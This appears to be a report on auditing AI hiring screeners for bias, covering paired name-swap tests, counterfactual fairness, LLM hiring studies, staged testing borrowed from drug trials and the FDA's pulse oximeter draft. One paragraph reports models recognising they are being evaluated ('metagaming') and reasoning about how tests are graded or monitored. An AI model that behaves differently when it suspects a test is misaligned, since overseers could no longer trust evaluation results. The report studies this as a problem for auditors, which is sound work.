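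Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known of these experiments in 2004. They answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, randomly assigning them names distinctive of Black or white Americans. CVs with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the racial gap in that experiment at 2.1 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* uses a figure of 1.6 points, which compares applications to the same employer for the same kind of job.

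An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so these researchers had to send different CVs and rely on random assignment to balance them. An auditor can give an AI screener the same CV under two names, unless the screener checks for duplicates.

### Running the test

1. Collect CVs that resemble real applications, with plenty near the pass mark. If every CV is excellent or hopeless, a small penalty for a surname will change no decisions.
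2. Make two versions of each CV that differ only in the signal. The names should come from a large pool, or the result may reflect a few odd ones. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex.
3. Assign the names to CVs at random, and submit the versions in random order.
4. Count the discordant pairs, in which the two versions got different decisions. Only these reveal a gap.

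Suppose an auditor does this with 2,000 CVs:

| | B surname selected | B surname rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| A surname selected | 860 | 40 |
| A surname rejected | 20 | 1,080 |

The net effect is (40 − 20)/2,000, or 1 percentage point in favour of A. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for pairs, compares the two discordant counts:

(|40 − 20| − 1)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 6.0

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The standard error is

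√[40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/2,000] ÷ 2,000 = 0.39 points

so the 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points. The effect is statistically significant, but it is also within a 2-point tolerance margin. If the auditor had compared separate groups of applicants with the same selection rates, reaching this precision would have taken more than 16 times as many CVs.

The employer still has a problem, because its written definition makes any use of surnames unjust, whatever the size of the difference, and the surname appears to have changed the decision on 60 CVs. If 30 of those decisions had changed in each direction, the net effect would have been zero, but just as many people would have been judged by their names. The report should therefore give both discordant counts as well as the net effect. In this case the vendor can hide names from the screener and repeat the test.

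A paired test detects only bias that depends on the feature it varies. Swapping surnames would expose a screener that marks down surnames common in group B. It would not reveal a penalty for career breaks, unless the auditor varied those too, or a reward for experience that firms had denied to group B.

### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and three colleagues proposed a more ambitious comparison in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that her membership caused changed as well. For an applicant from B whose CV contains the information x, this means

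P(D_A = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D_B = 1 | X = x, G = B)

where D_A is the decision she would have received as a member of A, and D_B is the decision as a member of B.

To calculate this, the analyst needs a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of the CV. Suppose that, in the model, people in B have two years' less experience because they were excluded from training. An applicant from B has three years' experience, so under the model she would have five if she belonged to A. If the screener requires four, it rejects her but would select her if she belonged to A, so the decision is not counterfactually fair. Swapping her surname would not reveal this, because both versions of her CV would list three years. A variant called path-specific fairness lets the analyst exempt some causal paths, such as the one through experience if the job really does require four years.

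*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) summarises the practical objections. Specifying how all the variables affect each other is difficult with a handful of variables and infeasible on an industrial scale, and a wrong model can give a wrong verdict. If another analyst put the lost experience at six months, the applicant would have 3.5 years in the imagined world, and the screener would reject her in both the real world and the imagined one. Very different causal models can fit the same records equally well, so data from past applicants may not show which analyst is right.

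A deeper objection is that an auditor cannot change a person's race or sex and leave everything else the same. Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019, and again with Lily Hu in 2020, that social practices partly constitute these categories. On this view, schooling, work and other people's expectations are part of what it is to be a woman. Suppose an applicant captained a women's rugby team. An auditor who changes the applicant's sex to male has to decide whether he captained a men's team, a women's team or none. Any choice relies on a view about which differences matter, which is part of what the test was meant to establish.

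James Greiner and Donald Rubin had replied in 2011 that researchers can study the effect of a trait as the decision-maker perceives it. Only what the employer sees has to change, not the applicant's life up to that moment. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a bundle of elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, and that researchers can vary some of these separately. These replies are enough to defend a paired test if the auditor claims only to have measured how the screener responds to a particular signal. *Bias in the Tails* takes this approach, using its racial labels as shorthand for what names signal. The replies don't justify the example of the imagined applicant with five years' experience, whose whole working life has to change.

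Signals of race are hard to choose. Keita and colleagues added a sentence about affiliations to each invented CV and asked four language models which group the applicant belonged to. For the full profiles, the models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended at least 98.5% of the time. They identified Native American applicants 48% of the time and white applicants 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The CVs for white applicants mentioned an alumni network and volunteer mentoring, which a recruiter might consider relevant to the job. Keita and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of race from the effect of what these sentences say.

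Even a correct causal model may lead to poor decisions. Enouen and colleagues describe a college that wants both more graduates and a more diverse intake. None of the policies that best balanced these aims satisfied any of five causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness. For the screener, counterfactual fairness is more useful for questioning the job requirements than as a test to pass.

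### When the output is text

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can draft a rejection letter, summarise a CV or suggest a salary, so its output may not include a yes-or-no decision that testers can count. Testers can ask the model questions with fixed answers, compare the texts it writes, or give it a realistic task and swap the names.

The best-known set of questions is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues released in 2021. A question in this style might say that a woman of 70 and a man of 25 started the same office job, and ask who struggled with the software. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version adds that the man kept asking for help, and the model should now name him even though the stereotype points to the woman. For questions with the information missing, the score is

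bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of definite answers − 1)

Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 950 of 1,000 such questions and names somebody in the other 50, following the stereotype in 40 of them. Its score is 0.05 × (2 × 0.8 − 1), or 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is close to the ideal score of zero, although four out of five of its guesses followed the stereotype. A model that always answered "unknown" would score exactly zero, so testers also need its accuracy on the questions that supply the information.

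Comparing free text is closer to ordinary use but requires judging how the responses differ. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this in its first-person fairness evaluation. A simulated user gives a name more common among men or among women and then asks for something, such as a fairytale. Another model, GPT-4o, rates whether the responses differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o's ratings are consistent with human ones.

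The auditor can test the vendor's CV summaries by counting a specific feature, such as mentions of leadership. Suppose she submits 1,000 CVs under both surnames. In 90 pairs only the A version's summary mentions leadership, and in 50 only the B version's does. Mentions are therefore 4 percentage points more common for the A versions, with a 90% interval from about 2 to 6. Language models can also give different answers to identical requests, so she submits the A versions again unchanged. This time 60 summaries lose their mention of leadership and 62 gain one. Most of the 140 differences in the name test could therefore be random variation, but the imbalance between 90 and 50 is much larger than the one between 60 and 62.

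Without the repeat, she might have told the vendor that surnames changed 140 summaries.

### Hiring studies that point in opposite directions

Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models the kind of test that Kline and colleagues had given employers. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of invented applicants for each, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. This produced 24,024 pairs per model for race, and twice as many for sex from 13 of the models. The results below are gaps in callbacks, in percentage points, for five of them:

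| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white names or men. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant racial gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the older bias and then improved. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not test the effect of any training method. Their prompt also gave the job title, firm and location but did not describe the work, so the models had little basis for judging whether anyone suited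 the job.

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but its decisions differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Gao and colleagues used a setting meant to make each model's answers repeatable, but Keita and colleagues cite evidence that identical requests can still produce different outputs. Without a test that repeats identical requests, nobody can tell how many of the 3,643 differences were due to the names.

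Keita and colleagues found a gap in the other direction when language models estimated salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills the same. Five models, including versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Llama, estimated a salary for each version while playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. When told to consider the entire profile, all five gave men higher average salaries in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The difference was $899 for GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter.

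The men's and women's CVs differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave both sexes the same wording on 300 CVs and ran them through four models. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one in the senior expert role. The wording associated with men raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap.

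These findings don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues. The studies used different models and prompts, and a model could put more women through to interview while suggesting lower pay for them. An employer that uses a model for both tasks has to test both.

Sex and race can also interact. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Testing all the Black applicants as one group could have hidden the lower scores for Black men.

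*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a CV with no name as a control. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while one Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either name than with none. Comparing only men's and women's names could have found no gap in either case. The results are hard to interpret because a CV without a name is unusual, but the control shows that the names affected the score.

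### What developers report about bias

Developers report their tests of new models in system cards. The bias and integrity section of one recent card from Anthropic, which makes Claude, covers political even-handedness, the BBQ benchmark and election integrity. BBQ is the most relevant of these to protected groups, but it tests answers to questions rather than decisions about applicants.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that used thousands of prompts to check whether six models treated opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A competitor therefore measured Gemini's score, and an employer cannot use it to judge bias by race, sex, age or disability.

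The scores also depend on the judge. In a check described in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 replaced Claude as the judge for 250 of the prompts. The two judges disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded neutral and helpful but had not done what the user asked. Disagreements like this could also affect a comparison of CV summaries, so people should check a sample of the ratings.

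OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports the first-person fairness evaluation described above. It uses more than 600 prompts and compares only names associated with men and women. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and considers them ten times as difficult as ordinary requests. The card therefore divides the rate of harmful differences between responses by ten and reports the result as an estimate for typical use. This adjustment is rough because prompts that exposed the older model's faults may not expose those of a newer one.

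OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has chapters on subjects including health, factual errors and cybersecurity, but none on bias. According to Fox News, OpenAI has covered political bias in a separate report, "Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs".

Developers release new models quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, about ten weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A vendor that changes the model behind its product should look for bias results on the exact version it adopts.

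### Why a good score may not carry over

Benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest. Keita and colleagues cite an examination of four bias benchmarks that found unstated assumptions in them. They also cite work showing that models can pass explicit tests of bias and still follow stereotypes when comparing two candidates. Another study they describe looked for bias in three tasks and found that it was negligible in answers to benchmark questions and most pronounced in advice on salary negotiations. An employer that relied on the benchmark would have missed the bias in the advice, which could cost people money.

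Small changes in wording can alter the results too. In one experiment that Keita and colleagues describe, acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of a request for a hiring email. In their own experiment, the role they assigned to each model widened the salary gap in some and narrowed it in others. An auditor should therefore test with the product's exact prompt, then vary it to see how much the results change.

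Sometimes bias appears only when a test is realistic. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added details such as company names and descriptions of workplace culture to simulated hiring tasks. Simple instructions to avoid bias no longer worked, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. This would also be disparate treatment. Keita and colleagues' experiment has a problem with realism too, because 2,483 of its 2,484 CVs have the words "Company Name" in place of the names of the applicant's employers.

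A CV like that might also lead a model to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored, and advises treating affected tests as if the model had seen the questions in training. It found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in its predecessor on a set of alignment tests, but very little when it replayed requests from real use. But replaying requests does not always solve the problem. On replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation 8.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from tests of other kinds of behaviour, so the rate in bias tests could be higher or lower. They also exclude cases where a model recognised a possible test but did not mention it in its written reasoning.

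Developers cannot foresee all these problems in the laboratory. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that researchers understand little about how development decisions affect fairness in use. It recommends that companies deploying these models run their own rigorous evaluations, because those companies are closer to the people affected.

For the screener's summaries, the employer should use stored CVs in their original format and the vendor's current model and prompt. On each CV, it can make four comparisons:

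- no change at all, to measure random variation;
- an irrelevant change, such as a different phone number, to measure sensitivity to trivial edits;
- a different surname;
- a different reason for a career break, such as study instead of caring for a relative.

The surname matters if it shifts the summaries in one direction by more than the first two changes do. The employer should repeat the comparisons whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt.

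A clear difference in wording may or may not affect who gets hired. Keita and colleagues found that models' summaries of CVs described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, largely because the CVs used such words. Recruiters might ignore this wording or interview fewer women because of it. To find out, the employer has to study recruiters as they use the summaries.

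## Adapting the stages of medical testing

Studying recruiters as they use a screener affects real applicants, so the employer first needs reason to believe that the screener won't seriously harm them. Drug developers face the same problem, so they test in phases and give a drug to more people only after it has done well in the previous phase. Several researchers have proposed similar phases for AI, and US regulators have drafted a test for a medical device that limits how much the device's errors may differ between people with light and dark skin.

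### What each phase of drug testing establishes

A new drug first goes through laboratory and animal tests. Trials in people then have four phases:

- In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to look for harmful effects and find a safe dose.
- In phase 2, they give it to some hundreds of patients to see whether it works and what side effects it has.
- In phase 3, they compare it with the existing treatment in a larger trial, usually assigning patients to one or the other at random.
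- In phase 4, after approval, the maker and the regulator watch for problems among ordinary patients.

Belenguer (2022), in *AI bias*, dates the US requirement for such trials to a 1962 law. He uses Vioxx to show why phase 4 is necessary. Merck withdrew the anti-inflammatory drug in 2004, after years on the market, because long-term use was linked to heart attacks and strokes.

Success in one phase supports only the claim tested in that phase. A drug that has passed phase 1 is safe enough for further trials, but it has not yet been shown to work. Likewise, a vendor who says a screener "has been tested" should say at which stage, because a good result on stored CVs is closer to the end of laboratory work than to the end of phase 3.

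### Efficacy and effectiveness

Efficacy is whether something works under controlled conditions, and effectiveness is whether it works in ordinary use. A drug can have efficacy without effectiveness if patients in a trial take every pill under supervision but patients at home forget half of them.

Fairness can disappear in the same way. On stored CVs, version 3 of the screener selects 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. Suppose that recruiters then notice that more of the candidates it sends them from B turn out to be unqualified, and begin to discount the whole group. They invite 90% of the qualified candidates they receive from A and 75% of those from B. The share of qualified applicants who reach an interview is

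0.80 × 0.90 = 72% in A, and 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% in B.

The software has no gap in true positive rates, but the hiring process has one of 12 points.

A system can also fail because it is used in a new setting, before anyone reacts to its output. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had passed internal benchmarks, but when outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised the model. A hospital could have found this fault by running the model on its own records, but that test would not have shown how its doctors responded to the alerts.

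### Three proposals to copy the phases

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) sets out phases for AI in health care alongside those for drugs and devices. Belenguer applies the pharmaceutical phases to bias in any field. Jacqueline You and four colleagues published a third version in 2025 for health systems introducing AI. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes this version in detail.

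| Phase | Park and colleagues | Belenguer | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Study users' needs, check the data, build and test the model | No separate phase | No separate phase |
| 1 | Tune the model and test whether people understand it | Look for bias in a closed virtual environment | Test on past records, or on live data that clinicians cannot see |
| 2 | Let intended users try it under controlled conditions | Look for bias in a secure open environment | Run it in live settings with limited visibility |
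| 3 | Run a clinical trial of decisions made with and without it | Assess its effects on four values, including fairness | Use it at several sites and compare it with standard care |
| 4 | Watch for declining performance | Monitor it, listen to affected groups and compensate people it harms | Monitor it, then recalibrate or withdraw it |

Park and colleagues best understand how software differs from a drug. An AI tool affects a patient only through somebody who reads its output, so they want trials to compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, rather than comparing the tool with clinicians. But they pay little attention to bias. In phase 0, developers check whether the data represent the patients and can run open-source fairness toolkits on the model. Park and colleagues mention biased algorithms again as a danger in phase 1, but their phase 3 doesn't compare results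 between groups of patients, which is where a gap like the recruiters' 12 points would appear.

Belenguer considers bias in every phase, but his analogy fails at phase 3. Drug researchers use that phase to compare a new treatment with the old one. His equivalent is an impact assessment, which lists the people affected, their interests and the possible harms. That is useful, but it can't show whether a screener treats group B better or worse than recruiters did. He also lets developers reorder the first three phases. This removes the main protection that phases give, which is that a system must pass one before it can reach more people. Phase 4 is the most original part of his proposal because it includes compensation, which neither of the other proposals does.

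You et al. offer the most useful model for an employer. Their process begins with past records, includes fairness checks along the way, and ends with withdrawal if the tool does badly. It also has separate phases for efficacy and effectiveness.

### Which proposals set a pass mark

A phase can stop a biased system only if somebody has decided how much bias is too much. Park and colleagues observe that the acceptable standard of accuracy depends on the consequences of each type of error, but they give no number. Belenguer names software and values to check in the phases, but gives no number either. In You and colleagues' phase 2, the implementation team sets thresholds for monitoring, but Anbil and Khot report no figure for an acceptable gap between groups. A hospital could follow any of these three approaches conscientiously and still release a system with a gap of 15 points.

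Bellibatlu and colleagues find the same omission in standards for reporting AI trials, which list what a report must contain but not what a system must achieve before a trial is worth running. Their framework, RISED, supplies default thresholds and gives verdicts of pass, fail or inconclusive. They tried it on data from about 100,000 hospital records of diabetes patients. The model passed the reliability test because its output barely changed when they recorded the same facts in a different format. It failed the subgroup test by a wide margin. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't, differed between subgroups by 0.262. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so this gap is more than half of the useful range.

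RISED covers only testing before release, and its thresholds come from the research literature rather than from evidence of how a gap affects patients. A regulator has come closer to a full scheme for one device.

### The pulse oximeter guidance

A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Skin pigment can affect the reading. *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), a submission from the campaign group Public Citizen, cites a review of 15 studies with 207,464 patients, in which Black patients were 67% more likely than white patients to have low oxygen that the oximeter missed. Such errors can also affect other diagnoses, such as sleep apnea. Clinics use oximeters to count interruptions in breathing during sleep, and according to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep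 apnea in Black patients* (2026), oxygen-based scoring picked up about 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white ones.

The FDA's guidance from 2013 recommended testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy adults, at least two of them with "darkly pigmented" skin. In January 2025 the agency proposed a much more demanding test in a draft, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Researchers lower the oxygen of healthy volunteers in a laboratory and compare each oximeter reading with a measurement from arterial blood. The draft recommends:

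- at least 150 participants and 3,000 pairs of readings, across oxygen levels from 70% to 100%;
- at least a quarter of the participants in each of three bands of skin tone, and at least 40% men and 40% women in each band;
- different participants from those the manufacturer used to calibrate the device;
- an analysis that includes everyone who enrolled, even if some of their readings are missing.

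Researchers measure skin tone in two ways. They match each person's forehead by eye to the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten shades, and group the results into shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. They also use an instrument to calculate the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) ÷ b*], in degrees

Here L* is the lightness of the skin and b* is its yellowness. When b* is 15, skin with an L* of 70 has an ITA of 53°, and skin with an L* of 30 has an ITA of −53°. At least half of the people in the darkest band must have an ITA of −50° or below.

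The device has to meet three criteria:

| Criterion | Limit |
|---|---|
| Overall error (the square root of the average squared error) | Below 3 points |
| Largest difference in average error between any two bands | Below 3.5 points when true oxygen is 70–85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher |
| Difference in average error for a 100-degree change in ITA at the sensor | The same two limits |

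The manufacturer has to show each result with statistical confidence, for instance with a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely within the limit. As in an equivalence test, the manufacturer fails if it has too little data to show this.

The separate limit on differences matters because a sensor can be accurate overall but much less accurate for one group. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an overall error of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". A different sensor could be exact for 70% of readings and 3 points too high for the 30% that come from people with the darkest skin. Its overall error would be √(0.3 × 3²), also about 1.6 points, but the 3-point difference between groups would be twice the 1.5-point limit. The Philips sensor may have no such gap, but we can't tell from the overall figure.

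A manufacturer whose device passes should state on the package that an evaluation found it to perform comparably across a wide variety of skin tones, and should include details of the study. The FDA plans to keep a public list of such devices. For prescription models, the label should also give the average error for each of the three bands. Abrams wants the main statement to give the size of the difference in performance between very light and very dark skin. This is a better idea, because "comparably" can describe any gap within the limit.

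None of this is in force. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed oximeters only among documents "under construction", below two lists of priorities. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that final guidance on oximeters was a second-tier priority for the following year. The device centre's news log, *CDRH New* (FDA, 2026), showed no final version between August and 25 November 2026. Even the final version will be a recommendation, not a rule.

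### Weaknesses in the oximeter test

Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Michael Lipnick, who works at a laboratory that tests oximeters, and his colleagues welcomed the draft but found several faults. The draft requires only a quarter of participants to be in the darkest band, and only half of those to have skin that the instrument measures as dark. The minimum is therefore 12.5% of participants, or 19 people in a study of 150.

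Lipnick and colleagues also object that laboratory results may not carry over to patients. Manufacturers often warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and the signal, and some data suggest that this could mask differences between skin tones. Under the draft, manufacturers should report signal strength but may still warm volunteers' hands, so the test measures efficacy under conditions that favor the device.

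The limits of 1.5 and 3.5 rest on preliminary data from one or two oximeters, according to Lipnick and colleagues. That is thin support, but these limits are still better than none, because critics can ask for different ones and a manufacturer can't choose its own after seeing the results.

### From oximeters to CVs

Most of the FDA's design has a direct equivalent for the screener:

| Oximeter | CV screener |
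|---|---|
| Oxygen in arterial blood as the reference | Independent assessors and a work test |
| A minimum share of participants in each band of skin tone | Enough qualified people in A and B, and among men and women in each |
| Readings across the range of oxygen levels | CVs from weak to excellent, with many near the pass mark |
| Different people for calibration and testing | Test CVs that the vendor did not use in training |
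| Analysis of everyone who enrolled | Files that the screener could not read count as rejections |
| Limits on overall error and on differences | A floor of 80% for every group, and a 5-point margin between groups |

The FDA's tighter limit covers the range in which doctors commonly decide whether a patient needs oxygen. An employer could similarly analyze applicants near the pass mark as a separate group, because a small penalty there can change who gets an interview.

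Following Abrams's suggestion, the vendor's label could report the gap instead of describing it. With invented results, it might read:

> In a test on 2,280 qualified applicants from each group, this version selected 82% of group A and 81% of group B, a gap of 1.0 percentage point (90% interval: −0.9 to 2.9). The test covered only clerical jobs and did not cover disability.

The comparison is weakest at the top of the table. Two laboratories would agree on the result of a blood sample, but two assessors may disagree about who is qualified, and they may share a prejudice. The oximeter also measures light in every hospital, while the fairness of a screener's selections depends partly on the employer's requirements and recruiters. A central test can therefore replace only the first stage of a longer plan.

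### A staged plan for the screener

The plan below has four stages. The employer writes down the stopping conditions before the first stage begins, and gives a named person outside the hiring team the power to apply them. An employer with vacancies to fill may want to keep using a faulty screener, as British police forces did with their biased face-matching software.

| Stage | What happens | Stop if |
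|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The vendor runs the screener on stored CVs from several employers, with assessors deciding who is qualified | The interval for the gap is not inside 5 points, any group falls below 80%, or surnames change decisions more than repeated runs do |
| Silent run | The screener processes three months of real applications, and nobody involved in hiring sees the results | Either group's selection rate is more than 8 points from the rate the offline test predicted, or the software often fails to read one group's files |
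| Limited use | One office uses it, and a second recruiter reads every application | Qualified people in either group reach interviews at a rate more than 10 points below the other's |
| Full use | All offices use it, with continuous monitoring and a yearly equivalence test | Monitoring shows a gap above 5 points, the yearly test fails, or the vendor changes the model without a retest |

The **offline test** harms nobody and can be large, so the employer should demand the most precise evidence here. A sample of 2,280 qualified people from each group gives the system an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is 2 points. The employer should also run the paired tests at this stage.

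**Silent run.** Hospitals use silent runs to see how a model performs on live data. Anbil and Khot mention one in which a model predicted which emergency patients would need admission while researchers hid the predictions from staff. For the screener, a silent run would reveal faults such as a new CV format that the software can't read. Recruiters are still choosing without the screener, so they will also interview some people it would have rejected. The employer can then find out how good those people are, which it couldn't do once the screener was in use.

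With 250 applicants from each group, chance alone would make the selection rates differ from the predicted ones by more than 8 points only about 2% of the time. But the run is too small to confirm the 5-point margin. It would include about 125 qualified people from A and 75 from B, so the interval for the gap in true positive rates would extend nearly 10 points on either side.

In a silent trial, recruiters must have no access to the tool's recommendations. Belenguer describes an Amazon tool that learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon said that it had never used the tool but, he notes, did not confirm that recruiters had no access to its recommendations. An employer that can't confirm this about its own recruiters has run an uncontrolled trial.

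**Limited use.** The screener affects decisions for the first time. The second recruiter reads every application without seeing names or the screener's output, and reinstates any qualified applicant whom the screener or the first recruiter rejected. The employer calculates the gap from the decisions made before anyone is reinstated, because no one will be reinstated this way in full use.

Suppose 200 people apply from each group, with the usual 100 qualified in A and 60 in B. The 10-point condition would stop a process with no true gap about 9% of the time, because of chance results against B, and would stop one with a true gap of 15 points against B about three times in four. False alarms are acceptable at this stage because a pause delays just one office.

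The employer should not judge the screener by how often the second recruiter overturns its rejections. If the screener works equally well for both groups, 20 of its 100 rejections in A will be mistakes, compared with 12 of its 124 in B, so its rejections in A will look about twice as unreliable. If the second recruiter overturned 20% of rejections in both groups, the screener would look even-handed, but it would have missed 25 of the 60 qualified people in B.

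**Full use.** The second recruiter now assesses a random sample of rejected applications instead of reading everything, so the employer still learns about people it turned away. The betting test can check the results after every pair. Recruiters should be able to record why they disagree with the screener, as doctors do when they override a computer alert, and applicants need a way to complain. If a condition is met, recruiters go back to reading CVs by hand, so the employer has to keep enough recruiters to do this.

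### Drift and retesting after updates

Drift is a change over time that makes old test results unreliable. Park and colleagues compare it to antibiotic resistance, in which the drug stays the same and the bacteria change.

Suppose the screener finds 85% of the qualified people in B who send conventional CVs, but only 60% of those whose CVs list skills instead of past jobs. If a fifth of the qualified people in B send skills-based CVs, the screener finds 80% of them overall. If local colleges start to teach that format and half of them use it, the rate falls to 72.5%. A gap of 7.5 points has opened, although the software hasn't changed. The employer could notice this early by tracking the share of CVs in each format, which doesn't require knowing who is qualified.

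An AI system can also lose some of its inputs. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, the model whose decisions were most sensitive to a change of cut-off used data from a national health survey that had dropped its questions on blood pressure and cholesterol that year. An employer may cause a similar problem by removing a question from its application form without telling the vendor.

When the software itself changes, how much to retest depends on what changed. The FDA's draft says that major changes to an oximeter's algorithm, its inputs or the patients it is for are likely to need a new submission. The same distinctions work for the screener:

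| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New screen layout for recruiters | A check that decisions are the same, and limited use if the layout could affect how recruiters read the results |
| New pass mark | Offline test |
| New model or new inputs | Offline test and silent run |
| New type of job or new country | The whole plan |

A quick comparison can show when a full offline test is unnecessary. The employer runs the old and new versions on the same stored CVs and counts the qualified applicants whose results differ. If the update changes the result for 1% of qualified applicants in each group, it can't have moved the gap between groups by more than 2 points. An old upper limit of 2.9 points would then rise to 4.9 at most, which is still inside the margin.

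Each version has to meet the original 5-point margin, not just do about as well as the one before. If the employer accepted every update that widened the gap by up to 2 points, five updates could widen it by 10.

US law also lets a device manufacturer agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make in a predetermined change control plan, and does not need a new submission for changes that follow the plan. A screener's vendor could offer its customers the same kind of plan, listing the expected changes, the test for each, and the result that would make the vendor withdraw the update.

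### Who decides whether a system has passed

Park and colleagues argue that, ideally, developers should not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases. All six worked for IBM, which sold AI for health care. Belenguer wants an independent transnational body with enough power to enforce the phases.

The history of oximeters supports the case for independence but also shows that having a regulator is not enough. Manufacturers can still run their own tests. Abrams reports that 13 of the 33 oximeters examined by a university laboratory failed the 2013 accuracy standard, and that as of March 2025 the FDA had not recalled any oximeter for poor performance. Much medical AI bypasses the regulator because US health organisations can use models they built themselves without FDA certification. A regulator for hiring software would need the power to test and remove products already on sale,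 as well as to approve new ones.

### Objections to the medical model

The most obvious difference between drugs and software is that software can change after approval. Tying each claim to a version deals with this when the software has distinct versions. It works less well for a system that learns continuously from its users, and Park and colleagues concede that such a system might have to repeat several phases at once. An employer can avoid this by requiring the vendor to freeze the model between tests. If the vendor can't, the employer has no stable product to make a claim about.

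Another objection is that a drug acts on a body in much the same way everywhere, while the effects of a screener depend on who uses it, so a trial at one company may show little about another. This is a good reason not to rely on one central approval, but it is a weak objection to testing in stages, because the silent run and limited use take place at the employer's own offices. Small employers would have to pool their results, and would learn less about their own recruiters.

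Testing based on the medical model is worst at detecting harms that are social and slow. People in group B might stop applying after years of rejection, or every employer in a town might come to use the same screener. Neither would show up in a three-month trial at one office. Phase 4 exists to find slow harms, as it did with Vioxx, but it would find these less easily. A patient who has a heart attack sees a doctor, who may report it, while a rejected applicant seldom learns that software was involved. Even physical harms can take a long time to lead to action. Researchers first reported the problem with oximeters and darker skin nearly 40 years ago. Employers can track how many people apply from each group each year, and vendors can compare results across clients, but these measures would only partly fix this weakness in the medical model.

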